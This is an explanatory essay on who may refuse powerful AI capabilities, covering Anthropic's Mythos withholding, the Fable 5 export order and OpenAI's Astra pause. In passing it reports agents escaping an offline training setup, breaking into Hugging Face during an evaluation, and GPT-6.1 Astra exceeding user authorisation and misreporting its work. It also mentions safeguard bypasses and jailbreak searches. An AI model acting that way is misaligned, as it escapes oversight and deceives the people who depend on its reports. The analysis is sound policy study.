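# Who may refuse an AI capability that affects the whole world

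## What it means to refuse a capability, and what standing is

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. To refuse a capability is to decide not to build it, release it, supply it to certain users or allow its use in a certain place. Both companies and governments make such decisions. The term does not cover a chatbot declining a user's request.

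Suppose a company tests a newly trained model and discovers that it can break into the browsers and operating systems that banks, hospitals and ministries use all over the world. Who may decide that nobody gets the model? The American company Anthropic faced this question in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it supplied only to partners it chose. A week after the announcement, Lie and Schneier's *The Mythos Question* (2026), published in a Canadian newspaper, asked who decides when AI is too dangerous. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* (2026) complained that Anthropic had decided "alone".

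That complaint is justified only if someone else had a stronger right to decide, or if Anthropic had a duty to hear someone out first. Whether either is true depends on what exactly the company refused and on what "may" means in the question of who may refuse.

### Training, release, supply and use

The earliest way to refuse a capability is to refuse the training run that would produce it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a regime in which companies notify their government before a very large training run, and in which a regulator might eventually approve or reject the run, as regulators already do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, so a government that wants to act sooner has to rely on a proxy. When Belfield wrote,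 the usual proxy was the amount of computation, with extra scrutiny for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Refusing a training run therefore means acting under uncertainty about what the model would do, and it gives up any good the model would have done along with the harm.

Belfield proposes a "release gate", at which a regulator decides whether a company may deploy a model based on independent tests. Those tests make the evidence much better by this point, but the model already exists. Its builder (the company or laboratory that developed it) can keep using it internally, and a thief can copy the numerical parameters that make it up. If the builder publishes those parameters, making it an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies.

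A builder can also release a model to some people and refuse it to others, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Unlike a blanket refusal, this lets those with early access use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited a small group of US firms in technology, cyber security, finance and open-source software. British banks got access at the end of April, according to Computer Weekly.

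Last, a country can forbid the use of a model on its own territory. Most governments could do this now, but it would do little against the danger in the example. If Spain banned every Spanish firm from using a model that breaks into software, an attacker in another country could still use it against a Spanish bank, and the bank could no longer use it to defend itself. Control over use protects a country only from what its own residents do with a capability.

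### Four meanings of "may refuse"

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld observed that people, including lawyers, use the word "right" for four different things. Teaching notes from Pomona College trace this observation to a 1913 article, and philosophers still use his classification. The definitions below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rights*.

A liberty, which the Encyclopedia calls a "privilege", is the absence of a duty. Someone is at liberty to pick up a shell on a beach because she has no duty to leave it there. In the same way, a company is at liberty to withhold its model if it owes the model to nobody. A liberty is the weakest of the four, and it puts no one else under any obligation. A rival that builds the same thing a month later does not wrong the company that held back.

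A power is an ability to change what somebody is obliged or free to do. When a ship's captain orders a sailor to scrub the deck, the sailor acquires a duty to scrub it. Governments have powers of this kind over companies under their jurisdiction. Export control laws, for example, require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In 2026 a US government directive led to the suspension of Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, three days after its launch. Milam, in *Stealing Fire is the Easy Part*, describes this intervention as coming "by export-control fiat".

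A party has a claim when another party owes it something. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay her. A country exposed to a new capability might assert a claim to be consulted by the builder before release, or to be compensated for damage afterwards. Neither claim would let the country veto the release. A builder that listens carefully to the objections and then releases the model has honoured the claim to consultation, and the claim to compensation applies only once the damage has happened.

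An immunity is protection against somebody else's power. For example, Americans have an immunity from being required to kneel before a cross, because the US Congress cannot impose that duty on them. A builder with an immunity from compelled supply could keep refusing even if its government ordered it to supply the capability, while a builder with only a liberty to refuse has that liberty until a valid law or order removes it.

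Ownership bundles all four, which is one reason arguments about who may refuse get confused. The owner of a computer has a liberty to use it, a claim that others not touch it, powers to lend or sell it, and an immunity against other people selling it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each of these has limits: she has no liberty to use the computer to hack into someone else's, and her immunity may not hold against a state that wants it as evidence. The bundle also doesn't govern what other people do with their own computers. A company that owns a dangerous model therefore has good grounds for saying that it may keep the model to itself, but owning it gives the company no grounds for saying that nobody else may have one like it.

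Standing is the entitlement to make a refusal that others ought to respect. How they ought to respect it depends on which of the four the refuser has. Others respect a power by obeying it, but they respect a liberty merely by not accusing the refuser of breaking a duty. The critics in *Persuasion* could, without contradiction, grant that Anthropic was at liberty to withhold Mythos and still deny that it was entitled to settle the matter for everyone else.

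### A builder with one of the four

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, shows how the four differ. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. That act, a statute from the Korean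 War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic had the liberty to refuse. It owed nobody a Claude without those two limits, at least until a valid order required one, and its chief executive repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Anthropic had no power over what the department did next. Hegseth said at the meeting that he had plenty of other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He was right in this respect, since Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a surveillance programme but could not stop the programme. Anthropic also had no claim to be consulted about how the department used other companies' models.

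The hard question is whether Anthropic had an immunity from compulsion under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If Claude without contractual limits is the same product on different terms of sale, the Act's broad language about allocating services arguably favours the government. An order to retrain the model to remove its restrictions would look much more like a demand for a new product, which the statute does not clearly authorise, and it would raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. Hegseth chose the designation in the end, so the litigation over it did not answer the question, and one can say only that Anthropic had no established immunity.

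Exercising this liberty also had serious consequences for Anthropic. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and it set aside one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product within the meaning of the statute by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. That reasoning matters for anyone who refuses by technical means. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

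### Court standing, ability and legitimacy

Anthropic had court standing, the right to bring a particular complaint before a particular court, and two courts heard its complaint and ruled. But the California court had to decide whether the government had punished a critic without due process. It did not have to decide whether Claude should be available for mass surveillance, and it left the department free to buy elsewhere. So a party can win in court without establishing that anyone else should respect its refusal. Conversely, a foreign hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may have a strong grievance against the builder but no court that will hear it.

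Being able to refuse a capability is also different from being entitled to refuse it. The two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic was entitled to hold the department to them, but it could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Someone who stole the model's parameters would be able to decide who gets the capability without being entitled to.

A decision-maker or procedure is legitimate when people have reason to accept its decisions even if they disagree with them. Legitimacy comes in degrees, and Belfield argues that a joint project of the United States and its allies could be more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single state. Legitimacy is also separate from being right. Anthropic may have judged Mythos well, but someone who fully agreed with its judgement could still object to how the company reached it. Milam, who worked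 on public trust for two nuclear fusion companies, says the AI and fusion industries differ in how they make such decisions. A fusion company cannot decide by itself that a reactor is safe enough to run, because that decision goes through an outside process that the public can watch.

### Why the effects cross borders

In three areas, the effects of a capability extend beyond the home state (the country whose law governs the builder), though the evidence is stronger in some than in others. If the effects stayed within that country, its politics could in principle settle the question of refusal.

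Computer security is the clearest example of a capability that affects the whole world. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to take over. One range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. The ranges are easier than real targets because they have no active defenders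 and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. But many systems are poorly defended, and the same programs run on them in every country, so an attacker who can exploit a flaw in a common program can do so wherever that program is connected to a network.

The financial system has the same problem and adds to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new types of attack than about shared digital infrastructure, common service providers and attacks that move faster than people can respond. The IMF writes in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that cyber risk "does not respect borders", and Computer Weekly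 reports that the fund also warned that emerging economies are disproportionately exposed.

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, estimate that the computing for one full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at current cloud rates, whether or not the attack succeeded. They also find that reports of critical software vulnerabilities rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, though they caution that such counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for vulnerabilities. This evidence does not show that a frontier model has yet caused a financial crisis, but it does show why a decision about access made in San Francisco concerns a bank supervisor in Madrid.

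Of the possible harms, biological ones spread most easily, since an outbreak need not stay in the country where someone bought access to the AI. The evidence that AI makes such harm more likely is mixed. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) assumes that its recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 among them, could be a serious help to a person with only basic technical training who wanted to produce a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. It judges that the models do not reach its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic is classifying its own products, and its classification of one smaller model, Haiku 5.5, rests on automated tests alone.

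The best public experiment with beginners found less benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. An analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

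The trial and the company's classification are compatible. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It is good evidence that the mid-2025 models it used did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic's threshold is not a measurement of what beginners achieve in a laboratory. Anyone who wants to refuse a biological capability at present has to argue from a small and poorly known probability of a very large harm. That is a reasonable kind of argument, but it makes the choice of who judges it important.

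### Nobody has a mandate from humanity

A mandate has to come from somebody. A company's directors answer to its owners and to the law of its home state. The American president answers to American voters. The IMF can warn its member governments and urge them to cooperate, but they have not asked it to decide which models the world gets. There is no world electorate, and no treaty assigns the decision to anyone. Under the affected-interests principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, most people on the planet would need a vote. Milam concludes that no existing institution has both the standing to decide and recognition from "both the governed and the governing", and it is hard to name a counterexample.

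Some parties may still refuse a capability, but each argues from something less than a mandate. The builder has a liberty to withhold what it made. Its home government has legal power over the builder, conferred by one country's citizens. Other affected countries have no jurisdiction, so they can assert only a claim. Investors, insurers and customers can withhold their own money, cover or business. The public has the largest stake but no obvious way to act together. International institutions could speak for many countries at once if those countries gave them the authority. Under a proposed procedure that does not yet exist, independent witnesses in several countries would examine the same evidence, and a set number of them would have to sign before anyone could take a dangerous step or stop one.

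## The case for the company that built it

The strongest case for the builder starts with its freedom not to sell. A company normally owes what it makes to nobody, so it needs no mandate to refuse to sell it. If a chemist discovers a new poison and leaves it out of her catalogue, her customers are no worse off than before. The same argument applies to an AI model that has not been released. It is much weaker for a service that hospitals already depend on, because switching that off would leave people worse off.

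The builder also learns of the danger first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the 7 April announcement, records that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. For most of those six weeks, the only outsiders who knew enough to object were the testers and partners Anthropic had told.

A company may be the first to learn of a danger and still misjudge it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and that some pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A company also gets some free publicity when it calls its own product too dangerous to sell. But Anthropic's claim had outside support, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview unusually capable in its own tests.

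A builder can also act within hours. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. In September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An outside regulator would hardly have heard about it by then. Speed is a good reason to let the builder stop first, but it doesn't justify giving the builder the last word once other people have had time to look at the evidence.

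The last premise is that the builder will get the blame. If attackers use a model to shut down a hospital, the public will blame the company that released it, whoever else approved the release. It seems unfair to blame a company for a harm it wasn't allowed to prevent. This premise is weaker than it looks, because the harm itself falls on the patients. Blame is also lopsided, since a company would hear a great deal about an attack that its model made possible and almost nothing about one that its model would have prevented if released.

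These premises support the conclusion that the builder may withhold its model, and that nobody should force a release before someone better placed has examined the evidence. They don't give the builder a right to release the model, because the first premise is only about refraining.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because the model could turn software flaws into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability worried Anthropic most. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of abusing it, and attacking a well-protected system usually takes several exploits in sequence.

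Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives examples. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers have fixed these flaws. For many others that had no fix yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

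Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability before long and wanted defenders to use the time before then. So it gave the model to a group of partners, on terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

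According to a footnote in the System Card, Anthropic's decision not to make the model generally available did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. So the company's best-known refusal was discretionary. This can be seen as good judgement, since Anthropic saw a danger outside its rules and acted on it. But the policy would apparently not have stopped the company's leaders from selling the model to everyone.

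The company had little precedent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, names only one earlier model that its developer at first withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI withheld it as a general precaution, without knowing how machine-written text would affect the world. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but thezvi considers the caution reasonable for its time.

Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from general release for nine weeks. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the first 50 or so, which had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also warned that a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said that its safeguards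 were "now robust enough for a general release".

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would defeat all the safeguards, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

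The two announcements are hard to reconcile. The first post may already have been out of date, or its writers may have had a higher standard in mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes an Anthropic product head who attributed the timing to growing confidence in the guardrails, and notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before. The filing doesn't prove a commercial motive, but people outside the company couldn't tell whether it had ended its refusal because the danger was under control or because the business needed the release. Any company that judges its own case will have this problem. A US government order cut off both models three days later.

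### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's refusals in the following months followed its written rules more closely. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on such a target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to qualify. In expert tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, needing only for the browser to open an HTML file.

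Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards. This is somewhat better than pure discretion because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with a published rule, although OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back a larger run until 28 August. It then restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

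For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further classifiers to catch the attempts that get past the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cyber sales as a critical revenue stream, so it was limiting a product it badly wanted to sell. This makes OpenAI's refusal more believable, but it also gives the company a reason to loosen the limits early.

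Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to exceed what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint adds that OpenAI had reduced the model's "laziness", its tendency to ease off when a task became difficult, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

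OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because the model was unreliable. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its System Card describes it as the best-aligned model the company had trained. The builder's claim to superior knowledge is much stronger in OpenAI's case. Nobody would ask a car maker for a mandate to hold back a car with bad brakes, and the maker's engineers know the brakes better than anyone. The danger from Mythos Preview depended on what strangers would do with a working model and on how many banks and hospitals had left their software unpatched. Anthropic knew its model best, but it had no special knowledge of how secure those institutions were.

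Builders can reach very different conclusions, even about their own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. The two companies were judging different models, so both could have been right, but neither had to persuade anyone else before acting.

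### Withholding and allocating

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written later in April, makes the broad complaint that Anthropic decided on its own. It argues that no regulator had the authority to make the company withhold the model and no government could have stopped a release, so people had reason to feel relieved but were not protected. The point about stopping a release looks weaker since the June order against Fable 5. A more precise objection would hold even if no government had been able to intervene.

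Anthropic could have treated everyone alike by releasing Mythos Preview to no one, but it chose about 50 organisations to receive it. This is allocation of a scarce good, and a seller's freedom not to sell justifies it much less well than it justifies withholding the good from everyone. A company that decides not to make a vaccine doesn't have to choose among patients, but if it makes a thousand doses during an epidemic it does, and the people left out can reasonably ask why. Similarly, a bank with access to Mythos Preview can find the holes in its systems before attackers do, while a competitor without access has to wait and is an easier target in the meantime.

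The choice of partners was also awkward because four of the launch partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and the first three sell access to its models through their cloud services. Their products run on so many machines that someone with no stake in Anthropic would surely have picked them too. But people who were left out had only Anthropic's word that its financial interest made no difference.

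Anthropic has a good substantive case for its choice of partners. In June it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible criterion if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited access. It also helps people far beyond the partners. When the Linux developers fix a flaw, every user who installs the update gets the fix, including users in countries with no partner. It does much less for a hospital that runs software written only for itself. Anthropic also describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, as the bottleneck, so the partners know about a growing number of flaws that are still unpatched.

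Anthropic's procedure was poor at first and has improved. In April the model went to a "handpicked" group, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June the company published its criterion. On 6 October it announced a verification programme with three tiers of access, which lets security teams apply and make their case. The April launch announcement had offered that chance to maintainers of open-source software, but not to banks or hospitals. Anthropic still decides on the applications, though the same announcement suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for such work. By June the company was planning to widen access "in consultation with the US government", which makes the charge that it decides alone less accurate, though it named no government other than that of its home country.

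*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) offers a more general defence of the builder. Wang finds the provider's authority strongest over whether a model should be released, or have access to dangerous tools, at all, because the provider may see jumps in capability or signs of misuse that no customer could observe in time. Wang finds it weakest over whether a particular action should go ahead inside a particular organisation, such as sending a file to an outside law firm or changing a payment system. The provider sees a command but doesn't know whether the law firm is an approved recipient or what breaks if the payment system goes down. Wang calls the danger of provider control in such cases "authority without consequence", because the customer has to live with the result.

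Glasswing fits this division fairly well. Anthropic decided who got the model, while JPMorganChase's chief information security officer, quoted by ASIS International, promised a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how the bank would proceed. Wang's concession to providers is more persuasive because he has no obvious reason to be generous to them. He works for a company and is arguing for a governance framework from his own earlier work that gives the customer final authority.

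Still, the reply answers only part of the objection. Wang leaves decisions about access, including the choice of partners, to the provider on the grounds that the provider sees the danger first. Seeing it first helps Anthropic judge whether the model is too dangerous for general release, and perhaps what security a recipient needs to prevent theft. (Just Security notes reports that unauthorised users had got into Mythos within weeks.) It helps much less in judging whether a water company or a hospital network needs the model more urgently, because that depends on the kind of local facts Wang thinks providers lack. The builder therefore has a strong case for deciding whether to withhold the model, a reasonable one for setting security conditions, and a weak one for ranking the claims of those who qualify.

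### What the law lets a builder refuse

American law gives a company acting alone wide freedom to choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognised this freedom in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it was reluctant to make even a monopolist share its assets with rivals. European law is somewhat stricter with dominant companies. Under the Court of Justice's judgment in *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company can break the law by refusing a rival something indispensable, if the refusal would eliminate competition from that rival and has no objective justification. An excluded security firm would find this hard to prove against Anthropic, because the risk of attacks is a plausible justification and a model is hardly indispensable if a competitor's model matches it on many benchmarks.

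The legal position changes when rivals agree to refuse together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had banned its members from competing on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the engineers could not justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition was dangerous. Two AI companies that agreed to keep models above a certain level of cyber skill off the market would have to show how their agreement differs from the engineers'.

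Companies may still lawfully make the same decision if they do so without an agreement. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Mythos and would also give it only to a small set of companies. Competitors may also jointly ask a legislature for rules that bind them all, since the Supreme Court protects joint lobbying even by companies that stand to gain from it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but it can't coordinate on pace without its rivals, and an agreement among rivals about when to release products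 is close to what antitrust courts condemn. Congress could grant an exemption, or a regulator could set the pace for everyone. Until then, the law is most permissive when a single company refuses alone, which achieves the least because its competitors carry on.

Directors' duties restrict a builder less than people often suppose. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, courts generally don't second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore give up a year of sales to avoid a disaster that might ruin the company. Anthropic has further room because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. OpenAI's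 commercial arm has taken the same form since 2025. But only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance. The statute lets directors consider the interests of a foreign hospital, for example, but the hospital can't sue to make them do so.

Pressure from a government that wants the product is a more serious limit. The US Department of War imposed two supply chain designations on Anthropic, and one still stands. The Washington appeals court upheld it on 25 September, and the company is challenging that ruling. Neither court that heard the dispute ordered the company to supply anything. So a company is still free to refuse, but the government can make refusing expensive.

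The Washington majority viewed training Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulating the product. Astra's safeguards also include training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. If other courts follow the majority and read its reasoning broadly, a company that sells such a model to the government might face the same charge. To avoid that risk, a builder would have to write its limits into contracts and depend on the customer to keep to them.

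### Who inside the company can refuse

Within a company, the board formally has the last word, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both added unusual checks. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses some of its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of its controlling foundation could halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own risk thresholds. The committee therefore has stop authority, the power of an identified body to halt a specified action rather than only advise against it.

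A board's formal power is of little use if the staff won't accept its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. A board that wanted to stop a popular and lucrative release could face the same opposition, although the dispute at OpenAI was not about holding back a particular model.

Safety officers usually see the evidence before the board does. The System Card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at Anthropic, before the company made an early version widely available to its staff. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A safety officer can block a release if company rules require her signature, but executives can overrule her if they only have to hear her opinion. Even the power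 to withhold a signature gives limited protection if the same executives can replace her.

Other employees have no authority over releases, but they can refuse to do the work. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss them for refusing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't let anyone stop a release.

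Employees have more influence when they act together. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is a more recent example. Amodei's essay appeared two months later under nearly the same title, but that doesn't show that the letter persuaded him. Executives can ignore a letter and continue a training run, but they take a bigger risk when the signers are researchers whom a competitor would hire immediately.

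## The case for the government of the company's home country

Unlike an AI company, the home government can stop a developer that doesn't want to stop, and it can stop that developer's domestic rivals on the same day. A law that binds them all leaves no domestic competitor free to carry on, and it avoids the antitrust trouble of a private agreement. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, as saying that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Only a body with authority over every developer in the country can do much about the least safe one.

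A government is also more accountable to the public than a company. Voters choose it and can remove it, courts can strike down its actions, and it doesn't depend on the model for income. In the same article, Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI compared industry self-regulation to a sport in which the players act as referee.

Another argument is that a government should be allowed to act before it is certain, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. A government that waits for proof may act too late. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics of government intervention underrate this point, though he doesn't endorse every use of it.

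The US government tested this argument in June 2026, when it acted against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It clearly had jurisdiction and the power to compel Anthropic to comply. It is much less clear whether the government was accountable to anyone or held all AI developers to the same rules.

### From an Amazon report to a worldwide shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme under which AI developers could show their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had briefly worked for the administration, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The scheme wasn't running yet when Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later.

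Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software flaws for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it.

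Accounts of the next few hours differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Axios' sources say that the company got 90 minutes to take the models down. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic could not have fixed much in 90 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restriction covered a programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's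 foreign engineers in San Francisco, but not American citizens or permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies outside the United States that could have given an independent opinion of the danger, lost access while it was evaluating the models.

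### The easing and the lifting

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted at length in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, selected organisations could have Mythos 5, the version with its cyber safeguards lifted, while the public still could not have Fable 5, the version with safeguards.

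The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

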